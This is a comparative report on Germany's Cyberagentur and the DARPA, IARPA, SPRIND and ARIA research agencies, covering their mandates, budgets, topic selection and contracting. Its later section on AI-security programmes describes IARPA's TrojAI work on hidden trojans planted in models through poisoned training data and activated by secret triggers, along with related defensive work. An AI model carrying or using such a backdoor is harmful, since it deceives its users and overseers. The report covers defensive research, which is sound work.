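# Germany's Cyberagentur compared with DARPA, IARPA, SPRIND and ARIA

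## What the five agencies are for, who owns them and what they spend

The Cyberagentur is a company owned by the German federal government that pays outside teams to do high-risk research on cybersecurity. Its full name is Agentur für Innovation in der Cybersicherheit GmbH, and it is based in Halle, in eastern Germany. The research it funds includes cryptography, mobile quantum computers and the security of AI. One programme, RSML, funds research on keeping machine-learning systems reliable when someone attacks or manipulates them. Another funds research on how to examine an AI system after a cyberattack so that the findings hold up in court.

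Observers have likened the Cyberagentur to DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds new technology for the US armed forces. The Cyberagentur partly accepts the comparison. Its annual research report, the *Jahresforschungsbericht 2025*, names DARPA as a model for taking on pioneering projects with uncertain outcomes. Other agencies have also imitated DARPA. The US intelligence services have IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity. Germany has a second agency, SPRIND, for breakthrough innovation in general, and the United Kingdom has ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

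These governments copied what is usually called the ARPA model, after DARPA's original name. Under this model, a small public agency does no research of its own. It picks a problem that looks hard but perhaps solvable, sets a goal and an end date, and commissions companies, universities or start-ups to work on it. A programme manager designs and runs the programme and decides which teams to fund. The agency expects many attempts to fail. With an ordinary research funder, scientists propose projects, other scientists review them, and the money tends to go to proposals that look likely to succeed.

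The German agencies use technology readiness levels (TRLs), a scale from 1 to 9, to describe how developed a technology is. At level 1 researchers have observed the basic principles. At level 3 they have experimental proof that the concept works, and at level 4 they have shown it working in a laboratory. At levels 5 and 6 the technology is tested outside the laboratory in conditions resembling real use. At level 7 there is a prototype in the actual operating environment, and at level 9 the finished system has been shown to work in actual use. The step from 4 to 5 matters most for the Cyberagentur because its remit used to stop there.

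Both German agencies are GmbHs, the ordinary German form of limited company. The state can own a GmbH outright, but the company hires staff and signs contracts in its own name, not as a department of a ministry. Ownership still gives the government a good deal of control, and the money comes from the federal budget.

### Mandates and users

DARPA is by far the oldest of the five. The US government created it in 1958 in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, according to SPRIND's position paper *Germany Needs an Agency for Military Innovation* (2025). It belongs to the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Its results are meant for the armed forces, though civilians also use some of them, such as the internet and satellite navigation. DARPA does not define its remit by readiness levels, but its budget roughly indicates how mature its work is. In the Pentagon's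 list of research spending, *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), basic research makes up 8 per cent of the agency's request for 2027, applied research 42 per cent and advanced technology development, which covers prototypes and field experiments, 48 per cent. Nearly half of the request is therefore for work that is mostly more mature than what the Cyberagentur normally funds.

IARPA was founded in 2006 and does for the US intelligence agencies what DARPA does for the military. It is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates those agencies and has been undergoing a reorganisation called "ODNI 2.0". IARPA is still operating, and in April 2026 it announced five new AI-focused research programmes to fill gaps in the intelligence services' capabilities (IARPA 2026). ExecutiveGov reported that its director, Russell Miller, is positioning the agency as the entry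 point for the services' technology requirements, with an emphasis on commercial innovation. That suggests a shorter horizon than the Cyberagentur's.

Congress may shrink the ODNI further. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the committee reported in May, would abolish the Intelligence Community Innovation Unit and several posts and councils. The bill's section on repeals does not list IARPA.

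ARIA is the youngest of the five agencies. The British Parliament provided for it in the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022, and it began work in 2023 under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It funds ambitious research that has a high risk of failure but would bring large benefits if it succeeded. Unlike the Cyberagentur, it has no assigned field, no customer such as an army or police force with first claim on the results, and no fixed range of technology readiness levels to which its funding is limited.

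SPRIND is more like ARIA than like the Cyberagentur. The federal government founded it in 2019 to promote breakthrough civilian innovations, with the research ministry in charge and an initial experimental phase of ten years. Its projects fall at technology readiness levels (TRL) 3 to 7, according to *Sicherheitsrelevante Forschung und Innovation* (2026), a chapter of the annual report by the Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation (EFI), which advises the German government. The results are meant to reach the market, often through a new company. The SPRIND freedom law of December 2023 does not confine the agency to civilian innovation, and SPRIND now also supports dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications.

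The Cyberagentur began with a cabinet decision in 2018, on the initiative of the interior and defence ministries, and became a company in 2020. The two ministries fund and own it jointly on behalf of the federal government. This shared ownership is unusual in Germany, where civilian and military research are mostly separate. The Cyberagentur argues that this separation often makes the state pay twice for the same knowledge. An attack on a power grid may come from a foreign state or from criminals, and repelling it takes much the same tools in either case. The agency's intended users therefore include the armed forces (the Bundeswehr), the police, the intelligence services, the federal office for information security and a federal agency that develops technical tools for the security authorities.

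The agency's mandate is to anticipate what these users will need in 10 to 15 years, so most projects start at an early stage of research. EFI describes the work as application-oriented basic research at technology readiness levels (TRL) 1 to 4.

That range has since widened a little. The Cyberagentur announced in *Strategy 2026-2030 sets a new benchmark* that it could in future fund work up to TRL 5 and 6 where a programme requires it, so that teams can test promising approaches under realistic conditions. Its *Präsentation Kurzvorstellung* (2026), a set of slides from January, is worded more cautiously, with TRL 1 to 4 remaining the rule and 5 or 6 possible in individual cases. Even so, the change alters the division of labour with SPRIND. On paper, the two agencies used to overlap only at TRL 3 and 4, but they can now overlap from 3 to 6, so they differ more in subject matter and intended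 users than in the maturity of the technology they fund.

In the rest of the strategy, the agency wants to advise the government as a think tank, build its own facilities for testing what its contractors deliver, and treat the transfer of results to public authorities as a binding part of its job. Dual use becomes a guiding principle for framing research questions. A project office in Dresden, close to Saxony's semiconductor industry, takes on trustworthy supply chains, and the robustness of AI is among the key technologies. Much of this addresses an obvious weakness of the original design. An agency that ends its work in the laboratory and serves users 15 years away depends on others to put its results into use.

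### Budgets

Science|Business, a news service on research policy, reported that the Cyberagentur's budget for 2026 is €109 million, its largest so far. When Green members of parliament asked how much the Cyberagentur and SPRIND had received over the past three years and would receive in 2026, the federal government classified both answers (Bundesregierung, 2026). It argued that budget and project details, taken together, could reveal the armed forces' future capabilities.

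The interior ministry's share of the Cyberagentur's budget appears to be line 544 02 of the draft federal budget, which covers disruptive innovation in cybersecurity and key technologies. The line does not name the agency, but the description fits. Bitkom's *Der Bundeshaushalt 2027 aus Sicht der digitalen Wirtschaft* (2026), a review of the draft by the German digital industry's association, lists the line at €40 million for 2027, up €0.4 million on 2026. If this is the interior ministry's share, that ministry supplies a little over a third of the agency's 2026 budget, which would leave about €69 million for the defence ministry. Bitkom called the small rise defensible given the state of public finances but would have liked a bigger one.

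| Agency | Amount | Year or period | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberagentur | €109 million | 2026 | Reported total budget |
| Cyberagentur | about €80 million | 2025 | Research programmes only |
| SPRIND | about €1 billion | ten years from 2019 | Original plan, an average of €100 million a year |
| DARPA | $4.41 billion | fiscal year 2025 | Actual |
| DARPA | $4.79 billion | fiscal year 2026 | $4.32 billion regular appropriation plus $0.47 billion from a separate 2025 law |
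| DARPA | $5.04 billion | fiscal year 2027 | Request to Congress |
| IARPA | not public | – | Classified within the intelligence budget |
| ARIA | £800 million | start-up years | The British government's opening commitment, spread over several years |

The figures are of different kinds. Those for DARPA come from the Department of War and follow the US fiscal year, which begins in October. They exclude DARPA's part in the Golden Dome missile-defence project, which is funded separately, with $698 million in 2026 and $174 million requested for 2027. SPRIND's ten-year total, like its figure of at least €151 million for 2019 to 2022, is what the agency expected at the outset, before the freedom law and before it took on dual-use work, so the average of €100 million a year is a poor guide to what it spends now. ARIA's £800 million is also a poor guide to current spending, because it was start-up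 money and not an annual budget.

The table has no spending figure for IARPA. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) puts the total request for the national intelligence programme at $81.9 billion. The committee keeps the details in a classified annex, apart from limited unclassified appropriations.

DARPA's total budget for 2026 is about 40 times the Cyberagentur's (44 times if a euro buys $1, 37 times if it buys $1.20). This is a poor comparison because DARPA also funds aircraft, space systems, electronics, biology and much else, while the Cyberagentur works only on cybersecurity, however broadly it defines the term. It would be fairer to compare the Cyberagentur's budget with DARPA's spending on cybersecurity alone, but the Pentagon's list no longer allows even an approximation. Until 2025 the list had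 a DARPA line for applied research in information and communications technology, which covered more than cybersecurity but left out any cyber research DARPA funded under other headings. That line was $353 million in 2025, about three times the Cyberagentur's 2026 budget. Since 2026 DARPA has sorted its applied research under broad purposes such as "Warfighting Performance".

The ratio also understates the gap between the two countries, because DARPA is a small part of American military research. Its $4.79 billion is 2.3 per cent of the Pentagon's research, development and testing budget for 2026, and US Cyber Command alone has $1.72 billion in the same budget. A Cyberagentur 40 times larger would still not give Germany what the US has, a military with enough research money of its own to develop successful prototypes further.

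Christian Hummert, the Cyberagentur's managing and scientific director, does not want it to grow at that rate either. He told Science|Business that he could probably get as much as he wanted from the military budget, but that the agency supervises its projects too closely to expand quickly. He also considers good ideas scarcer than money. The agency has still grown fast, from about twenty people at the start to 100 by the time of its 2025 report. Science|Business reported that it had recently nearly doubled in size within about a year.

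### The gap in defence

Germany has one agency for breakthroughs in general, SPRIND, and one for breakthroughs in cybersecurity, the Cyberagentur. Neither covers defence as a whole, which was one of EFI's main criticisms in 2026. SPRIND may support dual-use projects, but EFI judges that it is not suitably set up to develop breakthroughs for the Bundeswehr. The Cyberagentur knows the Bundeswehr well, but its subject is too narrow and its projects mostly stop too early. A team with a new kind of drone engine or armour would fit neither agency well. EFI argues that ordinary military procurement cannot meet this need because its structures are not designed to produce breakthroughs.

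As a remedy, the commission proposed that the government either enlarge SPRIND or found a separate agency. Either way, it wanted the agency to have wide freedom of action, cover a broad range of readiness levels and keep close ties to the Bundeswehr, whose planned innovation centres could link the two. Others have called for a European agency, but EFI prefers to start with a national one and look for partners in the EU and NATO later, because negotiating a joint agency would take too long. It also recommended giving the Cyberagentur more freedom to act quickly and a mandate to fund follow-on projects at higher readiness levels. The new strategy already partly meets the second recommendation.

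A year earlier, in March 2025, SPRIND had proposed SPRIND.MIL, a military sister organisation under separate management, with €1 billion over its first five years. That is €200 million a year, nearly twice the Cyberagentur's present budget. The new body would take technologies from TRL 3 to TRL 9, pay for pilot projects and field tests, and pit offensive and defensive systems against each other in war games with the Bundeswehr. SPRIND offered up to five full-time staff to set it up and wanted the core team in place by the beginning of 2026.

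In Science|Business' *How Germany’s innovation agency wants to set up a military offshoot* (2025), Patrick Rose, the SPRIND innovation manager who would probably have led the offshoot, SPRIND.MIL, gave a practical reason for making it a separate organisation. Military work needs security clearances, separate IT systems and the ability to keep some projects secret, and SPRIND was built for none of that. The argument is sound, but it also favours the Cyberagentur, which already runs projects too sensitive to disclose. The Cyberagentur's head questioned the need for another defence-focused body. Thomas Jarzombek, then the Christian Democrats' parliamentary spokesman on research, said the Cyberagentur was already the military version of SPRIND, though he welcomed competition between agencies. Rose's answer was that SPRIND.MIL would sit between the Cyberagentur, which does basic research, and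 the Bundeswehr's Cyber Innovation Hub, which brings existing products into the forces. He was right that the three would work at different readiness levels, but the difference in subject matter is an even stronger reason for a new body, since most military technology lies outside cybersecurity.

The coalition agreement of April 2025 promised to strengthen SPRIND and let it work in defence too, but did not mention a new agency. In January 2026 the Green members of parliament asked the government whether it planned a version of SPRIND specifically for defence. The government said no, and described SPRIND's current field as civilian and dual-use.

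## Who chooses the research topics

DARPA, IARPA and ARIA mostly let individual programme managers decide which problems deserve a programme. SPRIND also relies on individuals, though they often choose an inventor or a start-up rather than a research problem. The Cyberagentur starts with the needs reported by the armed forces, police and intelligence services, and several groups then narrow the list.

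### DARPA's programme managers

DARPA has roughly 100 programme managers, who together run about 250 programmes. They come from universities, companies, government laboratories and the armed forces, and most stay for three to five years. A 1998 law, which Congress later made permanent, lets the agency appoint scientists and engineers without the usual civil service competition and pay them more than the ordinary federal scale allows. These appointments last up to four years and can be extended by two. Other managers come on loan from a university, which remains their employer while DARPA covers their salary.

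DARPA deliberately keeps its programme managers' terms short. A manager with four years has a reason to start quickly and no career at the agency to protect. Turnover also brings in new ideas, because DARPA expects candidates to arrive with a problem they want to solve. However, managers often leave before their programmes end, and a successor may care less about the idea.

A new manager usually spends the first months talking to researchers, holding workshops and paying for small studies to find out whether the idea is merely difficult or actually impossible. The proposal then has to answer a set of questions known as the Heilmeier catechism, after George Heilmeier, who directed the agency in the 1970s:

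1. What are you trying to do? (The answer may contain no jargon.)
2. How do people do it today, and where does current practice reach its limits?
3. What is new in your approach, and why should it succeed?
4. Who cares, and what difference would success make?
5. What are the risks?
6. How much will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. Which tests, midway and at the end, will show whether it has worked?

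The answer to the last question gives DARPA a standard for deciding later whether to stop the work. The manager must name someone who would benefit to answer the fourth, so military need does affect DARPA's choices, but the manager has to make the case for it.

Inside DARPA, the head of a program manager's technical office or the agency's director can stop the manager's idea. The director hears the proposal with a small group of senior staff and makes the final decision. No outside panel votes on the topic. Once the director approves, DARPA publishes a call for proposals and the manager recommends which teams to fund. Congress can still intervene through the budget. In 2003 it cut off money for Total Information Awareness, a plan to search large collections of personal data for signs of terrorism.

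### IARPA, ARIA and SPRIND

IARPA chooses topics much as DARPA does. Its programme managers also serve limited terms, design their own programmes and answer Heilmeier's questions before the director decides on them. The main difference is that IARPA managers have to show that an idea would help the intelligence agencies, although those agencies do not commission the programmes. Russell Miller's plan to make IARPA the entry point for the agencies' technology requirements could bring its method closer to the Cyberagentur's.

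ARIA's programme directors have similar freedom, but they work more publicly. A director first describes an "opportunity space", a field that looks important and neglected, and then publishes a draft argument for a particular programme so that researchers can criticise it before ARIA commits the money. Critics can change or discourage an idea, but ARIA's leadership makes the decision. British ministers have little say over individual topics because the 2022 Act lets them give ARIA directions only on grounds of national security. ARIA also makes small grants for ideas that fit the field but not the director's programme, which gives some protection against a director with too narrow a view.

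Patrick Rose, an innovation manager at SPRIND, described the two ways its innovation managers work in Resilience Media's *Did you know Germany has its own version of DARPA* (2025). One is the "challenge", in which SPRIND sets a goal and teams compete to reach it over three years. After the pandemic, for example, health experts wanted a medical response within 100 days of an outbreak. SPRIND asked for one that would be ready on the first day, and the challenge attracted teams who were not virologists, including one that builds tiny cages out of DNA to trap viruses.

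SPRIND can also fund a technology without issuing a call. An innovation manager who finds a promising technology can give its inventors up to €220,000 to try to make it fail, and the results help SPRIND decide whether to invest more. SPRIND can therefore reject an idea on technical grounds before anyone has to judge it as a large project. The ministries sit on SPRIND's board with representatives of industry and academia, and Rose said that the ministries have no other involvement.

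### The Cyberagentur's route

Ideas for Cyberagentur projects typically come from users. People the agency calls "connectors" inside the armed forces, the police and the intelligence services pass them on. Hummert, its research director, told Science|Business that the agency always addresses a need and does not fund research merely because it is excellent.

Ideas also come from the agency's own staff. According to the Cyberagentur's *Innovation management* page, a team with varied training searches scientific publications by text mining, attends conferences, maps which countries and companies lead in a technology, and writes future scenarios. In its slides of January 2026, the Cyberagentur gives needs agreed with the security services, which it classes as demand, priority over those from trend analysis, which it classes as supply. It had already set the same order in its *Strategie 2022 2025*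 (2024).

Workshops and discussions in a scientific council then reduce the number of ideas. Staff have a good deal of influence here. The duties in a June 2026 advertisement for Cyberagentur's *Data scientist (m/f/d) in innovation management (m/f/d)* post include judging the potential of research ideas from inside and outside the agency and proposing new programmes. The job is very different from a DARPA manager's. Both have fixed terms, two years in this case, but the Cyberagentur post pays €67,000 to €85,000 on the public-service scale, and its holder supports a head of department instead of running a programme.

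Once a topic passes selection, the Cyberagentur's staff decide how broadly to frame the research question and write the tender. They may also commission a preliminary study. Before funding research on brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain, the agency commissioned a study on data security and the privacy of brain data, according to its 2025 report. An ethics commission can also demand a formal opinion on a topic that someone considers highly questionable. The agency calls this a "red button", although using it does not in itself stop the programme.

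The agency's owners have a further check through a supervisory board, which the Austrian Interior Ministry mentions alongside the scientific board in a 2026 magazine article on the agency. The Cyberagentur has named two members of the Bundestag, Wolfgang Hellmich and Jens Lehmann, among the supervisory board's members. The defence and interior ministries also control its funding, so a programme that both opposed would have little chance of going ahead.

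The users can be involved again when the agency chooses between teams. For HSK, a competition on protecting critical infrastructure against attacks that threaten its existence, the jury consisted of the agency's researchers and two outsiders, one from the federal office for information security and one from the Bundeswehr. The Bundeswehr juror, Lieutenant Colonel Christoph Kühn, said in the Cyberagentur's *Jahresforschungsbericht 2024* (2024) that he had already spent more than 20 working days on the competition and was the only juror without a doctorate. The outsiders were a minority, but they helped decide which approaches went forward.

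People with no link to the services can also submit ideas. Each year the agency sets a problem, and anyone may send in a two-page solution. The winner gets €100,000 to develop it. A competition on drone swarms drew entries from a 16-year-old hacker and an independent inventor. The German science news service idw named three entrants who had reached the next round, two of whom had applied as individuals. The winning ideas in the latest competition are meant to lead to a larger research project, which the agency will put out to tender. The agency still chooses the topic, however. The Cyberagentur's *Leistungsbeschreibung HAL2027* (2026) requires every entry to concern the secure office workplace of the future in public administration.

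### A person or a process

Hummert calls this approach "process-oriented" and contrasts it with the "person-centric" one of DARPA and ARIA. He told Science|Business that a brilliant manager may achieve a great deal, but that with the wrong person "you failed before you started". He concedes that his own method is slower, costs more and takes a lot of work, but he hopes it will lead to more successful projects. He added that it might simply be a matter of trust, and that he trusts people less than others do.

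He wants to adopt DARPA's competitions and risk-taking but not its way of picking topics. At a European research conference in September 2025, he called for "a truly European DARPA model", according to the Cyberagentur's *Europe discusses the future of disruptive innovation*. His example was pre-commercial procurement, in which an agency buys research in stages from competing teams.

His argument is stronger for a small agency than for a large one. If one of DARPA's 250 programmes has the wrong manager, the agency loses 0.4 per cent of its programmes. The Cyberagentur had 14 programmes running in early 2026, according to its *Small inquiry*, so one bad choice would spoil about 7 per cent of them. Its competitions typically cost €20 million to €50 million each. But a process can also go wrong, and its mistakes are harder to contain. A hundred managers with different tastes will make different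 mistakes, whereas if the Cyberagentur's council dislikes a certain kind of idea, every programme will lack it.

The main worry about committees is that they favour familiar ideas, and there is some evidence for this. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 15 medical research proposals to each of 142 researchers for scoring. The reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, so averaging such scores will tend to favour more familiar ones.

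Individuals with discretion can correct for a committee's preference for agreement. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2017) found that programme directors at ARPA-E, the US energy department's version of DARPA, preferred proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially when at least one reviewer thought highly of the idea. A committee that looks for agreement would have passed over many of these proposals. The study does not establish that the directors' choices were better than a committee's.

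Committees can still judge proposals well. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health and found that projects with better scores from expert panels produced more publications, citations and patents, even when applicants had similar track records. But the study covered only funded projects, so any brilliant but odd proposals that the panels rejected would be missing from the data.

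All three studies concern the choice between proposals, whereas Hummert is talking about the choice of a whole programme's topic. Research on the choice of topic mostly describes how the ARPA model works and when it should be suitable. In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) count programme directors' authority to design programmes and select projects among the model's defining features. They consider the model best suited to young technologies with a clear mission, in fields where good ideas have trouble finding support. Much of the Cyberagentur's work fits that description, which is some reason to leave that authority with programme directors.

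Hummert also overstates the contrast. Fuchs (2010), in *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*, found that DARPA's managers stay in constant contact with researchers, look for themes emerging among them and match these to military needs. The connectors and workshops in Halle do much the same. The difference is that a DARPA manager can act on an idea most others doubt after persuading two superiors, while at the Cyberagentur such an idea has to get through a series of discussions.

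The best argument for the Cyberagentur's process, though Hummert did not make it, may be that a service is more likely to want the results of research it asked for. Before joining SPRIND, Rose spent seven years at the US Office of Naval Research trying to find military buyers for the results of research programmes. He told Resilience Media that this was extremely difficult because the intended buyers had their own priorities and disliked risk. SPRIND addresses this problem by financing a technology until it is ready for the market. The Cyberagentur cannot take its projects that far, so it has good reason to involve the eventual users at the beginning.

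It is too early to judge the agency's choice of topics from its record, because projects normally run for five years and only five had been completed by January 2026. The federal government told parliament that month that the agency had dropped 26 projects within its programmes but had never cancelled an entire programme. Cancelling one would mean that the whole topic no longer looked promising. Hummert could cite this record as a sign that the process weeds out hopeless topics. A critic could answer that an agency that seeks high risk should have had at least one hopeless topic by now, so the process must be choosing safe ones.

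### How far the military decides

Hummert is partly right to deny that the agency researches whatever the military wants. He told Science|Business that the Bundeswehr's ideas are "often not feasible" and that the agency's mandate is to look well beyond present needs.

Some of the programmes seem unlikely to have been ordered by the military. The brain-computer programme gave €30 million to Zander Labs, a start-up in Cottbus, for a device that senses a user's attention without surgery, and the resulting headband is now being tested in hospitals. The agency has also funded work on disinformation in virtual reality. Another programme is about how cybercrime might develop by 2040, which is more useful to the police than to the army. The agency has some freedom to choose topics because its clients are two ministries and several services, and none of them can claim the whole programme for itself.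 Even Kühn, who sat on the HSK jury for the Bundeswehr, said the Bundeswehr would not be able to use the results immediately.

Other evidence suggests that the government's needs limit the staff's choice of topics. The agency's rule puts the services' needs ahead of its trend analysis, and its managers wrote in the 2024 report that meeting the requirements of the ministries and their agencies was an essential part of every project. Hummert's remark about unfeasible ideas shows that the staff can refuse a request, but not that they can easily pursue a topic no service has requested.

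The agency has also begun work with a much shorter horizon. SIGNAL Media's *German Cyber Innovation Agency Tackles Bureaucracy With Tech Challenges* described MARLIN, a 2026 competition with the German Navy in which teams have six months to develop systems for security at sea and test them in a North Sea exercise. Military judges assessed the entries in a similar competition the year before. Julian Laufs, the agency's head of strategic partnerships, said that it listens to start-ups and companies as well as to the military and police, and that direct feedback from the military was the real benefit for participants. MARLIN, with a prize of €100,000, is tiny compared with the main programmes. But it serves a need the Navy has now, and if such competitions took up a larger share of the budget, Hummert's claim would be harder to defend.

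## How contracts are awarded, checked and stopped

Once the Cyberagentur has chosen a topic, it usually pays several teams to work on the same problem and drops the weaker ones as the work proceeds. It does this through pre-commercial procurement, which covers only the research and development that comes before a product. SPRIND uses the same method.

The method, which the European Commission set out in 2007, relies on an exemption in EU procurement law. The law covers research services only if the public buyer pays the whole cost and keeps all the benefits. A buyer that leaves some of the benefits to the contractor is therefore exempt, and can state a goal without specifying the product and pay several teams for the same task. Hummert told Science|Business that Germany's military procurement office at first called this approach illegal. The office now asks the Cyberagentur for training sessions.

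### From an open call to one team

RSML, the programme on keeping machine-learning systems reliable under attack, has already gone through most of the stages. The agency described them in the Cyberagentur's *Focus* (2023) and the Cyberagentur's *AI training under fire* (2026):

1. In April 2023 the agency asked for ideas in five areas, such as checking training data and verifying finished models. It received eleven short concepts.
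2. A jury of the agency's own researchers and two representatives of future users chose five teams. In November 2023 these began six months of work on detailed plans.
3. Three teams went on to the research itself in December 2024 and spent a year on protecting training data against errors and manipulation.
4. All three passed the next review. Since January 2026 they have been working on how to secure the training process.
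5. After another review, which may eliminate more teams, the fifth phase follows.
6. A single team gets the contract for the last phase and tests its system in realistic conditions.

The Cyberagentur set aside €25 million for phases 2 to 5. The whole programme takes about five years, partly because the gaps between phases can be long. Writing the detailed plans was supposed to take six months, but research started more than a year after the teams had begun.

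According to Science|Business, a typical competition starts with six teams, costs €20 million to €50 million and lasts perhaps five years. HSK, the competition on protecting critical infrastructure, started with six teams, and each received €100,000 to work out its concept. Three advanced to a second round, for which the University of Hamburg's team received about €2.5 million, according to idw's *2,5 Millionen Euro*. In September 2024 the Cyberagentur kept two of the three and promised each up to €10 million (Cyberagentur, 2024).

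The agency can discard ideas cheaply in the early rounds. If the other second-round teams received as much as Hamburg, the four losing teams cost it about €3 million out of some €28 million. Dropping one of the last two would cost much more, because by then the agency could have paid €12.6 million for the losing approach.

Some programmes depart from this pattern. ÖvIT, which aims to prove mathematically that IT systems have no serious security holes, has five contractors, each with its own focus. The Cyberagentur (2025) put the cost at about €42 million over four years. It had paid for five preliminary studies to find out what was already possible and where research was most needed.

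The agency talks to the teams online every month and meets them in person every quarter. If progress is inadequate, it ends the project. Hummert prefers small teams because he once coordinated 18 partners in 11 countries for an EU project, and he thinks such consortia spend too much on management. Even so, one ÖvIT contractor has six subcontractors.

The Cyberagentur keeps part ownership of what its teams produce, which lets it veto use of the results abroad. Teams from the EU, Switzerland, NATO countries, South Korea, Japan, Australia and New Zealand can normally apply, but the agency controls the intellectual property more strictly if a team comes from outside Europe. The veto matters in practice because Oxford Ionics, a British company in the mobile quantum computer programme, has belonged to the American firm IonQ since 2025.

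Some teams worry that the veto will put off investors. Hummert answers that a start-up gains more from the prospect of German state contracts than from venture capital. That may be true for a company whose natural customers are security services. But pre-commercial procurement covers only the research, so a team can win the whole competition and still have no order for its product.

About 80 per cent of the agency's budget goes to its big competitive projects. Its idea competitions are far smaller, with a prize of €100,000. The one on drone swarms drew 66 entries, according to the Cyberagentur's *Innovative Ideen für die Zukunft Autonomer Systeme*, and the three finalists had to write detailed concepts.

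### How the other agencies contract and test

SPRIND's challenges are usually shorter and much smaller than the Cyberagentur's competitions because SPRIND wants to create successful start-ups, whereas the Cyberagentur wants prototypes the security services can use. Start-ups need money quickly and the freedom to sell to anyone, so a veto on foreign use would do more harm in a SPRIND challenge. The Cyberagentur's six-month MARLIN contest with the Navy is closer to SPRIND's format.

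DARPA can choose between ordinary contracts, grants and "other transactions", which are agreements outside most federal procurement rules. Congress first allowed it to use other transactions in 1989. Under these agreements, DARPA and the company can negotiate who owns the results, what accounts the company must keep and when it gets paid. This attracts firms that do not want to set up the special bookkeeping of a normal defence contract. If DARPA chose a team through a competition to build a prototype and the prototype works, the Pentagon can buy the product from that team without another competition. In Germany, by contrast, an authority generally has to start a separate purchase after a pre-commercial procurement.

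DARPA also divides its programmes into phases, each with measurable targets. A contract often commits the agency only to the first phase and gives it an option on the next. A dissatisfied programme manager can let the option lapse, which is much easier than terminating a contract. The Cyberagentur's phases serve the same purpose.

IARPA particularly emphasises independent testing. It pays some organisations to do the research and others to design the tests and measure the results. ARIA uses both grants and contracts, and reserves the right to fund nobody. Its current call on AI and cybersecurity, described on its *Safeguarded AI* page, has eight-week work cycles, and a round may end without any awards.

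### Five programmes on AI and security

Besides RSML, the Cyberagentur's programmes on AI and security include ATARA, on whether AI can use public information to invent new attacks on infrastructure, and HEGEMON, on how to evaluate foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT). The table compares RSML and HEGEMON with one programme each from DARPA, IARPA and ARIA.

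| Programme | Money | Teams | Test of success | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSML (Cyberagentur) | €25 million for phases 2 to 5 | 5, then 3 | Review after each phase | Fourth phase began in January 2026 |
| HEGEMON (Cyberagentur) | – | 4 | Every model takes every team's tests | Began in November 2025, runs to 2028 |
| AI Cyber Challenge (DARPA) | at least $22.5 million in prizes | 42, then 7 | Points for finding and repairing software flaws | Ended in August 2025 |
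| TrojAI (IARPA) | – | 4 | Hidden test models and a public leaderboard | Final report in January 2026 |
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | £59 million | 22 on theory, others on tools and applications | Proofs checked by computer, then attacks by a separate team | Running with a new plan |

German security authorities would like to use foundation models, but most come from American and Chinese companies that reveal little about how they built them. HEGEMON's four teams therefore adapt existing models to three jobs with maps and geographical data, including a chatbot that can find the medical facilities on a map and give their coordinates. Each team also writes its own benchmark, a set of tasks and scoring rules for judging such models. Every model is then tested on every benchmark on a neutral platform after 9, 20 and 36 months, according to the Cyberagentur's *Europe's path to a more transparent application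 of foundation models*.

A team could write a benchmark that suits its own model. The agency reduces this risk by also ranking each model on its rivals' benchmarks and by assessing the benchmarks separately. Besides accuracy, the criteria include resistance to manipulation, trustworthiness, cost and independence from foreign infrastructure, according to the *HEGEMON* page of dida, one of the four contractors. The first test was due in about August 2026, but no result seems to be public yet. The agency did not name a budget when it announced the teams.

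DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had a simpler test. Teams built systems that had to work without human help to find and repair security flaws in widely used open-source software. The seven best teams in the 2024 semifinal received $2 million each, as DARPA (2024) announced, and the top three in the final shared $8.5 million. In the final, the systems ran for about 143 hours, found 54 of 70 known flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. A successful task cost about $152 on average.

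DARPA and the teams released enough material for others to question the ranking. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study partly written by members of finalist teams, attributes most of the gap in scores to reliability. One system stopped working after its main computer ran out of memory, and the performance of two others dropped midway, probably because a very large project filled their disks. Standard fuzzing, which feeds a program altered inputs until it crashes, would have found 34 of the 63 planted flaws the study examined. A system that applied such basic methods reliably would have finished in the top three. The contest therefore measured engineering at least as much as new research, although a security service would also need reliable software.

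The seven teams agreed to publish their systems as open source. By February 2026 some were finding bugs in the Linux kernel, according to OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026). Outsiders still struggled to run them, because each team had built its system around its own infrastructure.

TrojAI is the closest American counterpart to RSML. A trojan here is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an AI model's input contains a secret trigger. An attacker can build one into a model, for example by poisoning its training data. IARPA asked four research teams to tell infected models from clean ones. The US standards institute NIST and three other laboratories ran the tests on models the teams had not seen, and outsiders could enter the public leaderboard. The rounds started with image recognition in 2020 and had reached large language models by 2024.

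*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), TrojAI's final report, judged that the most successful method was to work backwards from a model to the trigger. This method needs a lot of computing power, and techniques that worked on images often failed on language. Nobody found a way to remove a trojan with certainty, and the report calls large language models an unsolved security challenge. RSML's current phase tries instead to stop attackers from corrupting a model during training. TrojAI's results are a good reason to try this, since cleaning a model afterwards proved so hard. IARPA published how well its detectors worked, whereas the Cyberagentur's announcements on RSML name the teams that passed but give no scores.

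### Who stops projects and explains why

ARIA has been the most open about changing its plans. Its Safeguarded AI programme originally planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation that would develop specialised AI systems. ARIA funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare proposals, then cancelled the selection in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models were improving so fast that many of the planned capabilities would probably arrive anyway. Dalrymple already expected to choose no winner. ARIA's technology chief suggested stopping at once, and its chief executive agreed.

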